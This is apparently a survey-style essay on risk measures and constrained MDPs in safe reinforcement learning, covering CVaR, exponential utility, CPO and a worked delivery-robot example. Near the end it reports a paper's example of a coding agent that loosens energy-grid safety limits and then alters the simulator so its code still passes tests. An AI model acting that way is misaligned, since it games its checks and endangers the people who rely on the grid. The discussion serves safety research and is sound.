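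Exponential utility fitted badly with Q-learning, but in 2001 and 2002 Borkar published a version that works without a model of the environment. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, give its update, which with the sign of $\beta$ used here is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow-\frac1\beta\log\Big[(1-\eta)\,e^{-\beta Q(s,a)}+\eta\,e^{-\beta\left(r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right)}\Big],$$

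where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Because the agent averages exponentials, bad results have a stronger effect than good ones. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, a result of 0 lowers an estimate of 95 to about 45, while ordinary Q-learning would lower it to 85.5. A result of 100 raises it by about half a point under either rule.

### Conditional value at risk

Much of the later work in deep reinforcement learning uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is also a standard measure in banking regulation. It builds on value at risk, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)$, which is the return at the $\alpha$ quantile. CVaR averages value at risk over every level up to $\alpha$:

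$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du .$$

CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. The worst 5% of the gamble's outcomes are the 1% that pay nothing and 4% that pay 100, so its CVaR at the 5% level is $4\times100/5=80$. At $\alpha=1$ CVaR is the mean of all outcomes, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. The sure sum has the higher CVaR at every level below 20%.

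*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler definition, the mean of all returns at or below the $\alpha$ quantile. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions but not for the gamble. All of the gamble's outcomes are at or below its 5% quantile of 100, so the simpler definition averages them all and gives 99, which reverses the choice.

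| Score | Gamble | Sure sum | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99 | 95 | Gamble |
| Value at risk, 5% | 100 | 95 | Gamble |
| Mean minus 0.025 × variance | 96.5 | 95 | Gamble |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.05 | 82 | 95 | Sure sum |
| CVaR, 5% | 80 | 95 | Sure sum |
| Worst case | 0 | 95 | Sure sum |

### Planning one step at a time

Much of the research on these measures is about how to compute with them rather than what counts as harm. The usual way to solve an MDP is dynamic programming, in which the planner finds the best action at the last step, uses the result to find the best action at the step before, and so on. This works for the mean because rewards already earned do not affect which action is best. It also works for exponential utility. Because $e^{-\beta(r+G)}=e^{-\beta r}e^{-\beta G}$, a reward $r$ already earned multiplies the score of every future $G$ by the same factor,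 which leaves the best action unchanged.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade proved that no other continuous measure of the total reward allows exact planning of this kind, at least over a fixed number of steps without discounting. Such planning requires that a preference between two options never reverses when we add the same amount to every outcome, or when we mix both options with the same third option. CVaR meets the first condition but not the second.

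Suppose the agent faces the choice between the gamble and the sure sum with probability 10%, and otherwise receives 200. If it plans ahead by worst-5% CVaR, it should gamble, because zeros now make up only 0.1% of all outcomes and the plan scores 98, against 95 for taking the sure sum. But if it reaches the choice and applies the same criterion again, the gamble scores only 80, so it takes the sure sum. The agent therefore doesn't carry out the plan it judged best, a problem called time inconsistency.

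Discounting causes a similar problem for exponential utility. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at 37%, so a coefficient of 0.05 is effectively about 0.018. The agent would refuse the gamble now but accept it at step 100. Dynamic programming still works if the coefficient changes at each step, but the best policy then depends on the time as well as the state.

One way to restore step-by-step planning is to use a nested, or recursive, risk measure, which is applied at every step to the value of what follows. This solves a different problem, though, because the score then depends on when the agent learns the outcome. Suppose the 1% chance of nothing arises in two stages, a 10% chance of entering a risky state and then a 10% chance of failure there. The final distribution is the same as before, but nested 5% CVaR values the gamble at 0 instead of 80. In the risky state,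 the worst 5% of outcomes are all failures, so that state is valued at 0. At the first stage, the worst 5% of outcomes all lead to the risky state, so the whole gamble is valued at 0 too.

Nested exponential utility can also require a lot of data. Bahrami and colleagues studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset, without exploring, and proved that in the worst case the data needed must grow exponentially with $|\beta|/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and all else equal, doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies their lower bound by about 5,500.

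### A popular shortcut that was wrong

Another approach keeps CVaR of the total return but adds the current risk level to the state. In the example with the 200, the worst 5% of all outcomes are the worst 50% of those that occur after the agent reaches the choice. Its risk level there should therefore be 50%, at which the gamble again scores 98. Chow and colleagues turned this idea into a planning algorithm in 2015, and many others built on it.

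*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the algorithm can fail to find the best policy, however finely it divides the risk levels. In the paper's counterexample, the agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In A it can take a sure 0 or a bet that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In B it always receives 10. At a risk level of 50%, the policy that bets has a CVaR of −14 and the policy that refuses has a CVaR of 0, so the best possible CVaR is 0. The algorithm computes it as 4.

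The error comes from changing the order of moves in an imaginary game. CVaR at 50% is what the agent would get if an opponent chose which half of the outcomes counted. In the real problem, the agent commits to a policy before the opponent picks the worst half. In the algorithm's version, the opponent first decides how much of that half comes from A and how much from B, and the agent then chooses its best action. Moving second gives the agent an advantage it doesn't have in the real problem.

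Hau and colleagues list several papers whose claims of optimality fail for this reason, and note that the problem also affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They suggest researchers missed it because the method correctly calculates the CVaR of a fixed policy. Splitting up value at risk in this way can still yield the best policy. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the errors to requirements on the risk levels that can contradict one another. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy of this type is optimal for every starting risk level, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

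The result does not affect an older method, which adds the accumulated reward to the state. It relies on another formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_z\left\{z-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z-R,0)\big]\right\}.$$

For a fixed target $z$, the agent minimises its expected shortfall, and it can plan step by step if it tracks how much it has earned so far. The planner then searches for the best $z$. For the gamble, the best $z$ is 100, with an expected shortfall of 1, which gives $100-1/0.05=80$. The drawback is an extra continuous variable, which can greatly increase the computation needed for planning.

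Recent work tries to make this practical. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which planning with accumulated reward works, and presents a deep learning agent built on the same principle and tested in small grid worlds and the Atari game Pong. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) presents a form of Q-learning for CVaR that tracks a remaining budget. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to rewards learned from unreliable human judgements.

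In 2025, Marthe and colleagues went back to exponential utility and showed that only finitely many policies are optimal as $\beta$ varies. They also gave an efficient way to find them all. The planner can then pick the one with the best bound on value at risk or CVaR. They say the bound is tighter when rewards are varied. For the gamble, which has only two outcomes, the bound is loose, at about 23 compared with a true CVaR of 80.

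### Training on the worst episodes

Deep reinforcement learning usually adjusts a neural network by trial and error instead of planning exactly. A common method for optimizing CVaR runs a batch of episodes, keeps only the worst fraction $\alpha$, and updates the network to improve the actions taken in them. Greenberg and colleagues found that this can prevent the agent from learning a good strategy it has already tried.

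In the Guarded Maze, the agent loses a point per step, up to 32 points, and gains 16 for reaching a target. The short route passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and, when present, takes 32 points on average. The short route gives the best mean and the long route the best CVaR. During training with $\alpha=0.05$, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these were among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned from them. In most training steps, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes, and all of them scored −32. Because the scores were identical, the algorithm had no basis for preferring one action to another, and it stopped learning.

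Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that it is hard to escape. If 25% of episodes share the same lowest score and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. Their remedy, CeSoR, starts by learning from all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones, and it makes difficult conditions, such as an expensive guard, more frequent in training. Neither change was enough alone, since the agent learned the short route with only the first and stayed stuck with only the second. In a driving game, CeSoR reduced the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes by 28%, while the standard CVaR method did worse on this measure than ordinary training.

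Researchers were still working on the problem in January 2026, when *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* proposed another remedy. CeSoR makes only the final policy safer, and deliberately exposes the agent to more danger during training.

### Harms that the return does not show

All these measures depend only on the distribution of returns. If two robots clean equally well but one scratches the floor, they get the same score at every level of risk aversion unless the reward function penalizes scratches. "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", which introduced Safety Gym, argued for specifying safety separately from task performance.

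The distribution itself may also be wrong. Godbout and Durand note that CVaR gives bad events more weight by multiplying their probabilities, so an event assigned a probability of zero has no effect. If an agent estimates the distribution from 100 plays of the gamble, there is a 37% chance that it has never seen the gamble fail, and in that case every measure in the table gives the gamble a value of 100. Planners can guard against this by planning for the worst model in a set of possible models, as some of the worst-case methods in García and Fernández's survey do. This helps only if at least one model in the set includes the missing outcome.

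The return also doesn't show whether a loss is permanent. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps, without discounting. Its return is 990 whether it stalls for ten steps and recovers or destroys itself ten steps before the end. A longer horizon would make the two returns differ, but discounting limits the difference. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a steady reward, everything after the first 500 steps contributes less than 1% of the total.

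Some of the theory assumes that permanent losses cannot happen. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the CVaR of the cost of a single step in the long run, and one of its proofs assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state under any fixed policy. Moldovan and Abbeel criticised a similar assumption in work on exploration.

### Applying risk measures to a separate cost

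Defenders of risk measures can reply that a designer can record harm as a cost separate from the reward and limit the CVaR of that cost. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) does this because a policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still cause rare disasters. For example, a policy with a cost of 500 in 5% of episodes and zero in the rest has an expected cost of 25, so it meets a limit of 25 on the mean. Its CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes is 500, which is 20 times that limit.

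The algorithm estimates the whole distribution of future cost and penalizes the agent for cost. The penalty rises when the average cost of the worst recent episodes (the CVaR) exceeds the limit, and falls when it is below. On Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, the algorithm had the lowest cost in seven of ten tasks, with reductions of 19% to 63% on tasks that limit a robot's speed. It also changes how the agent estimates reward, so these results do not isolate the effect of CVaR. The main comparison reports average cost per episode, although the argument for the method is about the worst episodes.

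With a separate cost, the agent can avoid harm that does not reduce its reward, such as scratches on the floor. But the designer has to specify what counts as harm and how much is acceptable, which risk-sensitive control had seemed to make unnecessary. The cost must also distinguish permanent from temporary damage if that difference matters. CVaR still gives no weight to outcomes that the agent's model leaves out.

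## Constrained Markov decision processes: from communication networks to safety

Once a designer records harm as a separate cost, the simplest way to control it is to limit its expected total. Operations researchers and network engineers studied such limits for decades, mostly to control machine wear and message delays, before anyone applied them to the safety of learning agents.

### Machines and message queues

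*Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure* (1963) deals with equipment that wears out at random. An operator inspects it periodically and wants to replace it as seldom as possible, but must keep the probability of replacing it from certain undesirable states below set limits. A later paper, *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment*, limits the probability that the equipment fails in service. Work on constrained Markov decision processes therefore dealt with failure from early on. But each replacement started a new cycle, so it made sense to accept failures at some rate.

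In the 1980s researchers applied the same idea to communication networks. Lazar (1983), in *Optimal flow control of a class of queueing networks in equilibrium*, looked for the control rule that maximises throughput (the rate at which a network delivers data) under a limit on average delay. The best rule was a "window", in which the sender transmits until a certain number of packets are unacknowledged, then waits. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, treated the general problem of maximising an average reward under a limit on an average cost. They thought a designer might want to limit the prevalence of system crashes, among other things.

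Beutler and Ross called their limit "hard", as did Nain and Ross (1986) in *Optimal priority assignment with hard constraint*, where the limit was on the average length of a queue. Both limits were firm but applied to averages, whereas in work on safety a hard constraint usually means that a harmful event must never happen.

The theory also assumed that the system could recover. Beutler and Ross required that, under any fixed policy, the system could reach one particular state from every other state. If that state is an empty queue, the system cannot crash permanently.

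Papers on safe reinforcement learning usually cite Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) for the formalism. The book describes a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay, few lost messages and high throughput. It optimises one and keeps the others within limits. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* explains why networks needed this. Telephone networks had carried one kind of call, but newer networks carried voice, video and data together, and each kind of traffic had its own requirements. Some networks offered users a contract with bounds on delay, loss and throughput.

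Even in a network, a limit on average delay may not be enough. Zadorojniy (2004), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Application to Wireless Communications*, gives 0.1 seconds as the limit for voice traffic and says longer delays quickly become intolerable. If half the packets take 0.05 seconds and half take 0.15, the average meets the limit, but half the packets are late.

### The definition

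A constrained MDP (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_m$ and a threshold $d_i$ for each. In the version that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) use in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the expected reward and expected costs of a policy $\pi$ are

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_{c_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t c_{i,t}\Big],$$

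where $c_{i,t}$ is the value of cost $i$ at step $t$. The problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,m .$$

A policy that respects every limit is feasible. The agent gains nothing by staying further below a threshold than it has to.

Suppose an agent makes a series of trips and chooses on each trip whether to go fast or slowly. Going fast earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1. Going slowly earns a reward of 0.4 and has a cost of 0. The threshold on expected cost is 0.25 per trip. If the agent goes fast with probability $p$, its expected reward is $0.4+0.6p$ and its expected cost is $p$. The best feasible choice is $p=0.25$, which gives an expected reward of 0.55. Always going slowly earns 0.4, and always going fast exceeds the threshold.

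This compromise is sensible if the cost is packet delay, because short delays can make up for long ones. But if the cost is hitting a person, the optimal policy hits someone on one trip out of four. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* shows that with a single limit on a long-run average, a fixed rotation of actions is also optimal, so the agent doesn't need to choose at random. Here it could go fast on every fourth trip, and the timing of the collisions would be known in advance.

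No sensible designer would accept a threshold of 0.25 for hitting people, but lowering it changes only the number of collisions. With a threshold of one in a million, the optimal policy hits one person per million trips on average, and earns 0.6 more units of reward over those million trips than always going slowly. A threshold of zero, which some later methods use, would rule out going fast in this example.

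### Occupation measures and the need for randomness

For a small CMDP with known transition probabilities, a planner can find the best policy by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are not the actions themselves but how often the agent uses each action in each state. This is the occupation measure:

$$f(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

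The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values add up to 1. Both the reward and the cost are weighted sums of these values, so with one constraint the problem becomes

$$\max_{f\ge0}\sum_{s,a}f(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}f(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)d,$$

together with a condition that the agent can only leave a state as often as it enters it:

$$\sum_a f(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s,a).$$

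Here $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in state $s'$. From the solution, the planner computes the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ by dividing $f(s,a)$ by the sum of $f$ over all actions in $s$.

If a linear programme has a best solution, there is one at a corner of the region that the constraints allow. Without a limit on cost, the corners correspond to policies that choose a single action in each state. The limit cuts through this region and creates new corners, each between two old ones, where the agent mixes the two policies. In the example, the old corners are "always fast" and "always slow", and the new corner is a quarter of the way from slow to fast.

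Beutler and Ross described the mixture as the toss of a biased coin at each step, and added in a note that the agent needs to choose at random in at most one state. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* shows that, with several constraints, the agent never needs to choose at random in more states than there are constraints. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) attribute the need for randomness to the difficulty of meeting several constraints exactly, but the trips show that one constraint is enough to create that need.

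### Charging a price for cost

Linear programming needs a model of the environment and becomes impractical when there are too many states. The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price $\lambda$, called a multiplier, for each unit of cost. For a fixed price, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$. Beutler and Ross proved that as the price rises, neither the reward nor the cost of the best policy ever increases, which makes the right price easier to find. The full problem is

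$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ \Big[J(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)\Big].$$

Under certain conditions this has the same value as the constrained problem, a property called strong duality. A learning agent can look for the price while it improves its policy, by repeating the update

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The price goes up when cost is above the limit and down when it is below.

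In the example, going fast is worth $1-\lambda$ and going slowly is worth 0.4, so the right penalty is $\lambda = 0.6$. But with that penalty every policy scores 0.4, including the one that always goes fast. Subtracting 0.6 from the reward whenever the agent collides therefore doesn't guarantee that it will respect the limit.

Suppose instead that the price starts at 0, that $\alpha$ is 0.1, and that the agent goes slowly when the two actions are worth the same. Each fast trip raises the price by 0.075 and each slow trip lowers it by 0.025. The agent goes fast on its first eight trips, then soon settles into a cycle of one fast trip and three slow ones. Its average cost approaches 0.25, as it should, but it has hit someone on each of the first eight trips. If $\alpha$ were 0.01, it would hit someone on each of the first 80.

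### From queues to error states

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) used a CMDP for processes with dangerous states. One example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The reward is the plant's yield, and Geibel and Wysotzki thought it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the reward when lives are at stake.

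They gave entry into an error state a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, and ended the episode when the agent reached such a state. Since this can happen only once per episode, the expected undiscounted cost is exactly the probability of disaster:

$$\rho^\pi(s)=P(\text{the agent ever enters an error state}\mid s_0=s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The designer chooses $\omega$, the highest acceptable probability of risk. The agent tries to get as much reward as it can while keeping the risk at or below $\omega$, rather than minimising the risk.

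Their algorithm gives the agent the score $\xi V-\rho$, where $V$ is the expected return and $\xi$ is a weight. The algorithm starts with $\xi=0$, so that the agent first learns the least risky policy, and then increases $\xi$ until the risk exceeds $\omega$. Geibel and Wysotzki allowed only deterministic policies, partly to make the agent's behaviour predictable. In the example of the fast and slow trips, their agent would always go slowly, so a limit on expected cost does not by itself lead to scheduled collisions. But if going fast caused a collision only 20% of the time, going fast would satisfy the limit of 0.25, and their agent would do so on every trip.

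They tried the method on a grid where the agent slipped in a wrong direction 21% of the time, with $\omega=0.13$. The policy with the highest return exceeded the risk limit when the agent started from two of the squares. The least risky policy stayed within the limit but sometimes headed for a more distant goal. The algorithm found a policy in between. They also used the method to control a tank that feeds a distillation column, where the outflow had to stay near a set rate while the level and the concentrations of two substances stayed within given ranges with a certain probability.

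### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues extended the formalism to neural networks with thousands of parameters. One of them, Pieter Abbeel, had written the 2012 paper on reversibility with Moldovan, which the new paper cites as a reason to care about safe exploration. Their motivating example is a robot arm that learns to assemble a product in a factory and could injure people nearby. They wanted every policy during training to stay within the limit, whereas the Lagrangian method ensures at best that the final policy does.

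Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), improves a policy in small steps. It runs the current policy $\pi_k$ and estimates how much more reward and cost each action brings than the policy's usual choice in the same state. These differences are the advantages, $A$ for reward and $A_c$ for cost. CPO then looks for a new policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[A(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}[A_c(s,a)]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

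The averages use states that the old policy visits and actions that the new one would take. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, where the estimates are reliable. CPO shortens a proposed step if, by these estimates, it would break the limit. If an earlier error has pushed the cost too high for the usual kind of step to fix, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

Achiam and colleagues proved that, if CPO solves this problem exactly, the cost of the next policy is at most

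$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$, so the bound is useful only if $\epsilon$ is tiny. They also derived an update that never breaks the limit, but its steps would be too small in practice. To leave a margin for error, they added to the cost a learned prediction of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

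"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested CPO on simulated robots. In one task, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In another, it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, and in the simpler tasks almost exactly at it. The Lagrangian method usually respected the limit by the end of training but not throughout. For example, a four-legged robot exceeded the limit as it learned to run, because the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for cost, did not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the tasks where this was tested, but could greatly reduce the reward.

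Mistakes had much milder consequences in the tests than they would in the factory. The running task had no physical walls. The edge of the safe zone existed only in the cost function, and a robot that crossed it could walk back.

### Why the formalism appealed to researchers

The CMDP lets a designer specify the task and the limit on harm separately, which is useful because a fixed penalty for harm is hard to choose. When Achiam and colleagues trained the four-legged robot with a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, it incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. CPO needed only a limit on cost to find a workable trade-off between cost and reward.

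Researchers could also reuse most of their existing methods. A cost has a value function and advantages, as a reward does, so the same methods can estimate both. CPO adapts an existing algorithm, trust region policy optimization, and the Lagrangian method can use almost any algorithm that maximises reward. Duality also gave the approach a theoretical basis, although the exact results concern problems much simpler than training a neural network.

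Kushwaha and colleagues now call the CMDP the "prevalent formalism" for safe reinforcement learning. It made the problem easier to state and to solve with methods that deep learning researchers already used. These advantages fit the claim that the choice of formalism steers research, but they are also good reasons to choose the CMDP. For example, CPO could learn directly from experience, while reversibility required a model of the environment.

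### What the standard form leaves out

The occupation measure in the linear programme records how often the agent is in each state, but not whether the visits happen in the same run. An expected total discards that information. Suppose a robot carries a passenger on each of ten trips, and each trip lasts ten steps. It can expose the passenger to a toxic leak for one step on every trip, or for all ten steps of a single trip. Without discounting, the average exposure per trip is the same. If one step is harmless and ten steps in one trip are fatal, only the second plan kills a passenger.

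A designer who foresees this can add accumulated exposure to the state, or make a fatal dose an error state as Geibel and Wysotzki did. The CMDP can represent catastrophes, but it does not distinguish them from frequent small harms unless the designer encodes the difference. Discounting can also make late harm count for very little, just as it does with late losses of reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent certain to crash at step 500 would satisfy a 1% limit on discounted risk.

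The agent also has no reason to avoid a harm that has no cost function and does not reduce the reward. A robot that collects apples and avoids bombs can trample the garden without breaking any limit. Adding a constraint solves this only for harms that somebody has thought of.

A designer who sets a limit must also still decide how bad the harm is. *Probability Bounds in Replacement Policies for Markov Systems* considers an operator who knows only that failure costs far more than replacement. It limits the hazard instead of assigning it a cost, then calculates the range of costs that would have led to the same decisions. The two approaches are essentially equivalent. In the trips example, setting any threshold between 0 and 1 means accepting one more collision for every 0.6 units of reward.

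The definition of a CMDP also covers only the policy that solves the problem, not how the agent behaves before finding it. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that Geibel's method has to visit error states, such as car collisions and helicopter crashes, repeatedly to learn the risk.

CPO comes closer to safe exploration because it is designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update. But its guarantee depends on starting with a feasible policy, which somebody must supply. Standing still may be a feasible starting policy for a robot arm, but not for a car in moving traffic.

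## One robot judged by three formalisms

Suppose a robot delivers parcels and can take one of four routes. Route A earns 10 per trip, but on 20% of trips the robot scrapes a wall, which a person can always repair. Route B earns 12, but on 1% of trips the robot falls off a ledge, earns nothing and never works again. Route C earns 11 and goes through a flowerbed, which the robot permanently destroys. Route D earns 8 and harms nothing. The designer assigned a cost of 1 to each scrape and each fall. Nobody thought of the flowerbed, so destroying it has no cost.

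The table gives the figures that the three formalisms use. In the home state, the robot is back at its depot, the wall is in good repair and the flowerbed is intact.

| Route | Expected reward | Expected cost | Chance of getting back to the home state | CVaR of reward, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.20 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 11.88 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 9.6 |
| C | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

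Under a constrained MDP with a threshold of 0.05 per trip, the best route is B, which has the highest expected reward and a cost well below the limit. An unconstrained agent would also take B. If the designer instead requires a 0.995 chance of returning to the home state, B and C fail and A is the best route left. A robot that maximises its average reward over the worst 5% of trips takes C. None of the three criteria leads to D, the only harmless route.

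The return requirement rules out C only because the description of the home state includes the flowerbed. If home were just a place on the map, as it was for the Mars rover, C would pass and the robot would take it.

These results also assume that the robot sticks to one route. If it may choose at random, it can meet the return requirement by taking A and B half the time each, which raises its expected reward from 10 to 10.94. Moldovan and Abbeel encountered such mixtures in their experiments, where random policies sometimes made the agent wander and explore inefficiently. They had the agent take the safest of the proposed actions, which here would be A.

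### What each formalism leaves out

Each formalism has a different omitted failure mode in this example.

| Harm | Constrained MDP | Return requirement | CVaR of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped wall | Counts | Does not count, because repair is possible | Does not count, because the reward stays the same |
| Lost robot | Counts as much as one scrape | Counts | Counts only as a trip without reward |
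| Destroyed flowerbed | Does not count | Counts if the state includes the flowerbed | Does not count |

If a scrape and a fall have the same cost, A appears twenty times as harmful as B. Under the return requirement, the robot could scrape the wall on every trip without breaking the limit. Under CVaR, losing the robot is no worse than arriving too late to earn a reward.

The case for B also depends on treating each trip as a separate episode that starts with a working robot at the depot. In reality, a robot that always takes B has a probability of $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$ of surviving 100 trips. Its expected total reward over those trips is about 753, less than the 800 it would earn on D. An agent that maximized only its expected total reward over all 100 trips would take C for the first 92 and B for the last eight, when it has little future reward left to lose. If the 0.995 return requirement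 applied to the whole series, a single trip on B would violate it.

### Which repairs need foresight

A designer who wants to lose fewer robots could lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. B's expected cost then exceeds the threshold, and the best single route is C. Raising the cost of a fall from 1 to 10 has the same effect, because B's expected cost rises to 0.1. Either repair requires the designer to have recorded falls as a harm and to realise that the original settings treated them too lightly. Both repairs also lead the robot to destroy the flowerbed, a harm that nobody had considered and that B would have avoided.

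A cost of 1 for the flowerbed changes nothing on its own, since B remains the best route under the original threshold. The robot takes D only if the designer combines this cost with one of the other two repairs. Even then, if the robot may mix routes, it still takes B half the time and D half the time, for an expected reward of 9.94, and falls on one trip in 200.

CVaR also has an adjustable setting, the fraction of worst trips to average over. If the designer changes it from 5% to 20%, B's score rises to 11.4 and the robot takes B. But no fraction protects the flowerbed unless the designer penalizes destroying it.

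The designer needs less foresight with the return requirement. The designer must include the flowerbed in the description of the state, but does not have to call its destruction a harm. If the robot works from camera images that show the garden, the description may already include the flowerbed. But the designer must still exempt changes that the job requires, such as handing over a parcel, from the requirement.

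Side-effect penalties such as relative reachability discourage the agent from making states harder to reach, without strictly requiring it to return. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) counts irreversible damage to the agent or its environment as a side effect, so the fall and the flowerbed both qualify. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines the undiscounted reachability of a state as the highest probability, under any policy, of ever reaching it.

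Destroying the flowerbed makes half of all states unreachable, the ones where it is intact. A fall makes almost all states unreachable, but happens on only 1% of trips. If the penalty has weight $w$, C scores $11-0.5w$ and B scores about $11.88-0.01w$, while A still scores 10 because the wall is repairable. A therefore beats C once $w$ exceeds 2, but beats B only once $w$ exceeds about 188. The designer doesn't need to foresee either harm, but a weight that is too low will still lead to lost robots.

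*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a designer can usually patch a reward function against a failure once someone has identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes.

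They also prove a lower bound on how much information a designer must supply to make a highly capable agent safe. The basic proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extension lets outcomes in the same known group share a value. A designer who has thought of flowerbeds has probably partly protected vegetable patches too, so a delivery robot's designer may need to supply less information than the basic bound suggests. But grouping does not help with harms unlike any on the designer's list.

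### Translating one formalism into another

The strongest objection to the idea of steering is that a designer can get all these results from a constrained MDP, and if researchers can express a harm in the standard formalism, the formalism cannot have prevented them from studying it. To reproduce the return requirement, the designer assigns a cost of 1 to any trip that leaves the robot unable to return to the home state and sets the threshold at 0.005. The expected costs are then 0 for A and D, 0.01 for B and 1 for C, so the best single route is A.

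Moldovan and Abbeel made the same translation for long explorations when they solved their problem as a constrained MDP. Their framework can also require the agent to get home within a fixed time, or limit the probability that it leaves a set of safe states. A designer can combine any number of these constraints.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) also translates CVaR into a changed reward, $r'=z-\max(z-r,0)/\alpha$, where $z$ is a target, and maximises the expected value of $r'$ over both the policy and $z$. For the delivery robot, with $\alpha=0.05$, the best $z$ is 11. The expected value of $r'$ is then 11 for C, 8.8 for B, −9 for A and −49 for D, so a robot that maximises the ordinary expected value of $r'$ takes C. The same substitution works in a constraint.

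The method in that paper applies CVaR to the reward of a single step, which here is one trip. To apply CVaR to a total over many steps, the agent also needs to keep track of what has happened so far. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) add the running cost to the state so that they can limit the CVaR of the total cost.

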